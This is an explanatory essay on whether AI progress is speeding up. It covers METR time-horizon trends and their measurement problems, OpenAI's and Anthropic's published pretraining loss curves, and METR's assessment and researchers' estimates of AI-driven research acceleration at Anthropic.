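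METR's original estimate was that horizons doubled about every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated how the rate had changed by August 2025, and Faisal gives the rate in METR's latest update:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3x |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9x |
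| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5x |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10x |

The doubling time seems to shorten with every row, but the rows are not equally reliable. Only a handful of models set records in a single year, so one strong release can change that year's rate a lot. The task suite also changed in January, when METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 and used it to re-estimate 14 of the 33 models in the first version. With the new suite, horizons grew about 3x a year before 2024 and were growing about 10x a year by early 2026. The November figure is also 10x, so growth sped up after 2024 but has not clearly sped up again during 2026.

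Earlier forecasts also suggest that the change was real. In January 2026, Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. To allow for a faster recent trend, she predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Astra's horizon of a working week, about 40 hours, is twice what the old trend implied, although METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

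If growth in reinforcement learning were the only cause of the faster rate, progress should slow once reinforcement learning catches up with the rest of training, which Epoch AI thought might take only about a year. Measured time horizons show no such slowdown yet, which is weak evidence that the faster rate has other causes too.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, its estimated time horizon depends on a few failures on the longest ones. Cotra pointed out that METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and had more often guessed how long the very long ones would take people.

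The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. With horizons doubling every four months, that range equals more than a year of progress, so it is far too wide to show whether the growth rate changed over a few months.

Longer tasks would help, but measuring human performance on them takes a lot of expert time. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, and a failed attempt gives no completion time to average. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks, with estimated human times, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

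Some of the open-ended tasks test judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A time horizon can't summarise such results well, because a person may need a week to design a good evaluation while a model produces a useless one in minutes.

### Is human time a good scale?

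Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed version 1.1 with data from 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data, and required only that longer tasks never become easier on average.

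An analysis of METR's task suite found that the curve of difficulty for AIs against task length is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A typical half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

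To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of their method beat the baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. The largest gains were for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new methods gave almost the same success curves.

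The reanalysis does not undermine the exponential trend, nor is it meant to. It also estimates an ability score for each model directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks even where its minutes are misleading, and any bend in the chart should also appear in the ability scores.

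The flat stretch is more worrying because something similar could happen with longer tasks. The suite's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate beyond that. If week-long programming tasks were only slightly harder for AI than day-long ones, a small improvement would multiply the horizon by five, and the chart would show a dramatic acceleration. Conversely, a stretch where difficulty rose steeply with length could make steady progress look like a slowdown.

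Repeated runs of a task also give less information than independent runs would. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task should have ended in all successes or all failures, but 83% did. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so ten attempts at one task can't replace a larger set of tasks.

The human completion times are uncertain too. METR lacked usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the completion times as large as the typical difference between two people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

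But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a fall from seven months to four is a reduction of 43%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so mistakes in the human times could explain that fall only if they affected long and short tasks very differently.

ErnestScribbler identified one error that might distort the measured growth rate but lacked the data to test for it. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of recent models, and true growth would be even faster than the chart shows.

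The agreement between METR's two versions is weaker support for the trend than it seems, because the second doesn't independently replicate the first. Of the 170 tasks in version 1.0 and the 228 in version 1.1, 155 are the same (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026).

### What labs train on

The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study all concentrate on programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works best in these subjects, and benchmark designers prefer them, because a program can check the answers. An average over many benchmarks may therefore exaggerate how fast AI is improving in general.

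A lab could also train for a particular test without intending to cheat. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) notes that only a few of METR's tasks took between two and four hours, and that most of those came from cybersecurity contests. METR had published descriptions of the tasks. A lab that trained heavily on such contests could raise its model's horizon without making it much better at other software work. Such a distortion could affect influential forecasts. *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

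Tests on ordinary work give lower estimates of what AI can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80% success, obtained by converting ECI scores to METR's scale, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the companies' tasks and standards of success differ from METR's, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

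Most of these results concern how capable models are, not how fast they are improving, and a model can be poor at judgment while improving at it quickly. Naam does find that OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, but four months of data from one company can't establish a trend. Testing the objection properly would require giving the same judgment tasks to every new model for several years.

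A bias towards programming is less of a problem for predicting an intelligence explosion than for forecasting the whole economy, because programming is a large part of AI research. But researchers also have to choose which ideas to pursue, which resembles the tasks on which METR found models weak.

### Do the indices share an artefact?

The three measures overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They score many of the same models in related subjects, so one successful change in training would raise all three. ECI, the mathematics index and METR's horizons also use the same S-shaped formula for the chance of success. If that formula misstates how much harder the most difficult tasks are, it could distort all three trends in the same way.

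Higher spending on each answer is probably the most important thing they share. Reasoning models write thousands of words before they respond, so a chart comparing them with older models compares answers that cost very different amounts to produce. The improvement is real for users willing to pay, but part of the bend may come from buying more computation rather than from faster progress in making models. A version of ECI that allowed every model the same computing cost per answer would help separate these two causes. Of Epoch AI's four measures, WeirdML V2, which limits attempts and forbids tools, comes closest to this, and it is the only one without a bend.

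Models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that this difference could explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss has broken from its trend while ECI and METR's own index, MCI, have not.

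## What do the labs' pretraining records show?

ECI and METR's time horizon measure finished models, so they can't show whether any single stage of training has sped up. Two labs have published figures for pretraining alone. OpenAI released its models' pretraining loss on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic released its own curve twelve days later. If loss fell faster without a matching increase in spending or staff, that would be some of the best evidence for a feedback loop.

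### From probabilities to loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers show the model the first three words and check how much probability it gives to the last one. They repeat this for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. Here are invented figures for two models:

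| Next token | Weaker model | Penalty | Stronger model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 15% | 1.90 |
| like | 40% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 5% | 3.00 | 10% | 2.30 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.07 | | 1.63 |

A model's perplexity is e raised to the power of its loss, which comes to 7.9 for the weaker model and 5.1 for the stronger one. On average, the weaker model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI calls its loss figures log-perplexity because loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

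Loss also measures how far a model could compress a text. A token to which the model assigns a probability of 50% takes one bit to store, and a token at 25% takes two, so better predictions make a smaller file. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that pretraining creates the intelligence in modern AI by training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness that intelligence.

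Researchers find loss useful whether or not they accept that view. Once a model scores 100% on a benchmark, the benchmark can't measure further improvement, but loss can keep falling as long as the text contains patterns the model has missed. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the article that accompanied Anthropic's curve, that labs also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

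### Why steady progress should flatten the curve

Loss falls towards a floor as effective compute (C) grows, following a scaling law:

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

The second term is the avoidable loss. The constant A depends on the text, and α sets how quickly the avoidable loss shrinks. In the MIT team's small experiments on Transformers, α was 0.093. If effective compute grows 12x a year, the avoidable loss is then multiplied by 12^(−0.093), or 0.79, every year. Suppose that loss starts at 1.00 and the floor is 0.50:

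| Year | Effective compute | Loss | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | |
| 1 | 12 | 0.897 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 144 | 0.815 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 0.750 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 0.698 | 0.052 |

Each year removes about 21% of the avoidable loss, and there is less of it to remove each time. A steady exponential trend in effective compute therefore looks like a slowdown on a chart of loss. Even a straight downward line would mean that effective compute was growing faster every year, and a line that steepened would mean that its growth had sped up sharply. (Better training data could also change A or α, but that would count as algorithmic progress.)

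### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI measured 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. These are some of the values, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the probability that each implies for a typical token:

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
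| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses are low. A drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 means the model could compress the same code into a file 23% smaller.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of the data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the series, placing the join where it best matched the data. They left out an internal OpenAI model whose loss was lower still. Loss fell about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and under five months at the later one.

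The factor of seven is imprecise. Different ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten, according to Techkoll, and the steep line covers only about nine months. A straight line also fits the earlier period badly. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT launched with, and GPT-4, released only months after that launch, in March 2023. It then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026), before improving again with GPT-5.3. The factor of seven therefore comes largely from comparing the recent drop with this long plateau.

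Even so, the second drop needs explaining, since scaling laws predict that loss should fall ever more slowly. AI systems may have begun to speed up pretraining research. OpenAI may have put much more computing power into pretraining, or used up a backlog of ideas. Or the test may exaggerate the improvement. Cotra and colleagues discuss what additional data would help decide between these explanations. One candidate is the chart Raschka would like to see, with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI simply trained them with more compute. If they lie well below it, OpenAI's methods or data improved.

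### Catching up after a stall

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that widely known events explain most of the bend. By this account, OpenAI tried and failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. Around March 2026 it had a new model, codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having fixed its problems, OpenAI could apply everything its researchers had learned in the meantime and put the chips it had accumulated into a few increasingly large runs. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

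The dates fit well. The plateau lasted for most of the period when OpenAI was supposedly stuck, and the break came within about a month of Spud. gw also estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so there was time for another run between the two.

GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, also supports this. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, its loss was similar to GPT-5.5's. OpenAI had therefore reached that level about a year before the supposed acceleration, by making the model very large, and then returned to models with a higher loss. A chart of the lowest loss achieved so far would not show the part of the 2026 fall that took OpenAI down to GPT-5.5's level, because GPT-4.5 had already reached a similar loss.

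The scaling law allows a rough check on the size of the gain. Rearranging it gives the growth in effective compute that a given fall in loss implies:

yearly growth factor = e^(yearly fall in loss ÷ (α × avoidable loss))

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the loss floor for its code, so the table gives results for three possible values. The calculations assume that α is 0.093 and that the average loss is 0.90 before the break and 0.82 after it. The last column covers the change from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in the autumn of 2026.

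| Assumed floor | Before February 2026 | After February 2026 | Whole period since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3x | 8x | 1.7x |
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 25x | 2.3x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 190x | 3.9x |

The growth rates before the break are surprisingly low, because the industry's largest training runs were growing 4x to 5x a year in compute alone, and better algorithms should have added to that. The plateau is therefore at least as odd as the fall that followed it, and something was holding OpenAI's pretraining back. Over the whole period, effective compute grew no faster than we would expect from the steady trends in hardware and algorithms.

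These figures depend on an exponent from small models trained on a different kind of text. If the true exponent were half as large, every factor would be squared, and the last column would run from about 3x to 15x. That is still close to 12x, the product of 4x growth in compute and 3x growth in efficiency. The calculation can't rule out some real acceleration in 2026, but the data can be explained without it.

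A backlog of unused methods can make loss fall steeply only until the backlog runs out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same pattern in a hypothetical where AI companies agree not to train models below a certain loss. Researchers would keep finding better methods that nobody could use at full scale, and a company that later broke the agreement could progress very quickly until it was back near the original trend. If OpenAI has been working through such a backlog since February, its loss should start to fall more slowly at some point, perhaps in 2027. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, comparable to the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. We should therefore learn more from the next few models than from the thirteen published so far,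 although a large enough backlog could keep loss falling steeply for another year.

### Could the bend be an artefact?

Don't Worry About the Vase reports Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is a product of how OpenAI took its measurements.

One involves the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the chart corrects for this. Suppose the old tokenizer divides a piece of code into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.91, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has an average loss of 910 ÷ 950, or 0.96, so it looks worse. An uncorrected switch might have hidden some progress after GPT-4, making the plateau look flatter than it was. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused a fall that began in 2026.

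The choice of test material is a more serious worry. OpenAI tested its models on code, and Ord has argued that recent models train with more focus on code. A lab that doubled the share of code in its training data would probably lower its loss on a code test even if the model became no better at anything else. Labs usually make such a change when they start a new pretraining run, so unlike the tokenizer, it could produce a sudden break. Raschka gives "how much code to put in the training mix" as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining.

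Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested whether the choice of text matters. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of their underlying pretrained models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, so a model that was good at predicting code was usually good at predicting other text too. This makes it less likely that the bend comes only from a focus on code. However, each mix combined three datasets, and losses on individual datasets didn't always correlate as strongly. OpenAI tested on a single source, its own codebase, and acknowledges that the sample is small.

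A small sample is less of a problem when comparing models than it would be in a poll. Every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually hard sample is hard for all of them. But an unrepresentative mix of programming languages or styles could still skew the comparison if one generation of training data happened to cover that mix better than the last.

Two other facts suggest that much of the improvement is real. Models with these low losses produced new results in mathematics, which has little to do with OpenAI's codebase. A rival lab using a different test set also found that its loss had been falling faster in 2026.

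### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its data on 4 December, in the article by Kaplan, its chief science officer. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR added this comparison to its earlier analysis and suggested that the changes differ partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

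That difference fits the catch-up explanation. A lab that never stalled has no backlog to release, so its curve should bend less. If AI assistance were the main cause at both companies, we would expect a clear bend at Anthropic too, because its researchers also rely heavily on AI tools. But a catch-up at OpenAI can't explain whatever bend Anthropic's curve does have, which could come from more computing power or AI assistance.

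The curves can be compared only by shape. The two labs used different test data, so a lower loss may only mean that one lab chose more predictable text. O'Shei (2026) notes in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that even models of identical capacity will have different losses if their tokenizers or vocabularies differ. Ivanov avoided the tokenizer problem by converting every loss to a scale that doesn't depend on how a model divides up text. A common test set would remove the difference in test data, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create one fairly easily.

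Comparability matters to the labs because Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as part of a proposal for limits based partly on loss. Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Such limits would also make loss a less reliable record of progress. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model assigns that letter a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A company that wanted to stay above a limit could look for subtler ways to raise its model's loss without making the model less capable. The figures published so far predate any such limit, so the labs had no reason to inflate them.

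### What loss leaves out

Reinforcement learning hardly affects these figures, because the labs measure loss on the pretrained model. Reasoning step by step before answering doesn't lower them either, as Pachocki acknowledges. According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved results on measures such as ECI but barely changed loss.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on ECI, a measure of capability. That 22-point gap is larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Anyone who followed only OpenAI's pretraining loss through 2024 and 2025 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped, while capability measures were speeding up.

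Ivanov's data allow a rough estimate of how much progress is not reflected in loss. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its loss and release date, and it accounted for 90% of the variation between models. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress would have happened without any improvement in loss. The share may be different for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which were not in the study.

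### Why the capability indices show no break

If pretraining accounts for about half of progress, a fall in loss several times as fast as before should show up in the capability indices. It hasn't shown up in either ECI or the METR Capability Index (MCI). Epoch AI dated the earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was flat.

METR's suggested explanation, that models differ in how much they gain from longer answers, comes from a 5 December note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, which Techkoll summarised. They think benchmark scores depend on both the quality of the pretrained model, which loss measures, and how well a model uses extra output tokens, for example to check its work or try another approach. ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model that uses them better can score higher with almost the same loss. They suggest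 that the balance between these two factors has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

Suppose an index rises 16 points in one year, with 14 from better use of output and 2 from lower pretraining loss. The next year it rises another 16 points, with 7 from better use of output and 9 from lower loss. The index rose at a constant rate, but the contribution from pretraining more than quadrupled.

This would require one source of progress to slow just as the other sped up. The two changes may be linked, because a lab has limited chips and researchers, and putting more of them into pretraining leaves fewer for reinforcement learning. Growth in reinforcement learning was also bound to slow as it caught up with the rest of training. The METR note presents its explanation as a hypothesis, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

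The indices and the loss series might also disagree for the simpler reason that the loss series comes from one company, whereas the trend in ECI follows whichever company has the best model. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, separates the ECI record by lab. Each lab's scores began to rise about twice as fast at one point, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic would have adopted later, although the data are sparse and noisy. If so, the industry-wide ECI trend in 2026 mostly reflects Anthropic's models, and a sharp improvement in OpenAI's pretraining could easily fail to show up in it.

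Comparing OpenAI's loss with OpenAI's own capability scores would avoid this mismatch. METR's explanation can also be tested. If it is right, limiting every OpenAI model to the same small number of output tokens should make scores follow loss much more closely, because the newer models would have little room to reason at length. Scores should then be nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and rise steeply in 2026.

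## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Charts of capability and pretraining loss can show that progress has sped up, but not why. To find out whether AI tools are responsible, someone has to see how a lab's researchers work, how much computing power they use and how quickly their unreleased models improve. METR did this at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. This is the most direct evidence so far of a feedback loop, but outsiders can check only a small part of it.

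### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI tools. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it examines, although they give it free use of their models.

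The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), so the earlier trend must have been about 15.

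That interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that the figure fell to 1.4x when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that the figure may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR estimated about 2x overall for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or 3x.

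METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, that would make it about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It was less sure about the first months of the acceleration, in late 2025, when it thought other factors had probably played a larger part.

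The published assessment gives little support for the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. At least one Anthropic researcher favoured a different explanation, a factor other than AI that is redacted in the assessment. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

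METR's judgement still deserves some weight because it saw the data and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Its team had not expected to find a large acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's figure is not independent confirmation, because METR used Anthropic's data.

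Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic had written in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

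### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimated the size of the researchers' speedup.

Her calculation starts from effective compute. Better tools for researchers raise only the part of it that comes from algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. When overall progress becomes s times as fast, and algorithms used to account for a share a of growth on a logarithmic scale,

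speed-up in algorithmic progress = 1 + (s − 1) ÷ a

If overall progress doubled, this gives 3x if algorithms used to supply half of the growth and 2.5x if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5x to 3x, but widens the range to 2x to 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next, she assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments are equally important:

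rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, speeding up algorithmic progress by 2x to 3x requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour, because the labour needed grows with the square of the speed-up.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to hold the new pace. Suppose the quantity under the square root sign has to quadruple every year, so that research input (its square root) doubles, to keep algorithms improving at the old rate. After four months at 2.5 times the old rate, researchers have used up ten months' worth of ideas. Research input must then be 1.78 times its starting level, but ordinary growth in staff and chips has raised it only 1.26 times. Closing the gap requires another factor of 1.41, which takes twice as much labour. An uplift that started at 6.25x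 would have to reach 12.5x within those four months. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed today is about 10x, though she thinks it could be substantially higher or lower.

| Quantity | Main assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | AECI is a good measure of capability | 2x |
| Algorithmic progress | Training compute kept growing at its old rate | 2–3x |
| Labour when the acceleration began | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute kept to its old trend | 4–9x |
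| Labour in autumn 2026 | New ideas have become harder to find | about 10x |

Cotra compares a 10x uplift to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, and being able to think, read, type and talk ten times as fast. This is more than giving each researcher ten assistants, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done in a day as one person.

The square makes the result very sensitive to the starting figure. If overall progress sped up 1.4x, as METR found when it included every developer's models, algorithmic progress sped up only 1.6x to 1.8x by the same formula. The labour uplift before diminishing returns would then be about 3x, which is still large but would mean people were doing much more of the work.

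Cotra's naive extrapolation of the trend implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with each better model speeding up work on the next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

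If progress were compounding quickly, new models should start to score above METR's fitted line. A first check came on 4 December, when Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) points out that Kaplan's article mentions an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. At 29 points a year, that lead amounts to about three months of progress. A commenter there calculated that Anthropic's recent pace would have taken it to about 185 by mid-November, so the new score is roughly on trend. The faster pace has continued. This model shows no sign of further acceleration, but one model a month after METR's assessment is far too little evidence to rule it out.

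### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, worked out what an eightfold increase would mean for research as a whole. (He was giving his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.) Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumes that it used to take up half of their time, that the new code is as good as the old, and that AI doesn't help with anything else. In the simplest economic model,

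research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

so eight times as much code yields √8, or 2.83, times as much research.

This result hardly depends on how easily code can substitute for other work, because researchers would respond by changing how they spend their time:

| Code and other work are | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time spent coding | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to substitute | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
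| In between | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Easy to substitute | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If more code is of little use without more thinking, researchers who can code faster will spend less time coding and more time thinking. To produce eight times as much code in so few hours, AI would have to make coding enormously faster. If code can replace other work, researchers will spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour would produce the same amount of code.

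The quality of the code matters more. AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than the code that important experiments depend on, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, the ten who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the estimated uplift is only about 2x.

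Researchers may also write code they barely need. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. But he doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. He estimates the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5x.

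A labour uplift of 2.5x is only a quarter of Cotra's figure. Under her formulas, applied in reverse, it would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast (√2.5) and speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. This matches the lower end of METR's range and the estimate that included every developer's models, but is less than a doubling.

The two estimates differ partly because Kwa's is several months older and counts only help with code. By his formula, reaching 10x would require the increase in code multiplied by the increase in other work to equal 100. Researchers with eight times as much useful code would have to do more than 12 times as much other work, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results. With 16 times as much code, they would still have to do six times as much other work. Cotra's figure is therefore plausible only if AI was helping greatly with research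 judgement by October. In April, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from its new Claude Mythos Preview model was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

### What researchers say about themselves

Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own uplift at about 12x, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to her calculation. In March, the median answer in a company survey was 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a 4x uplift literally, as equivalent to every technical employee working four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings as well as at the computer. It considered a true 4x very unlikely at the time.

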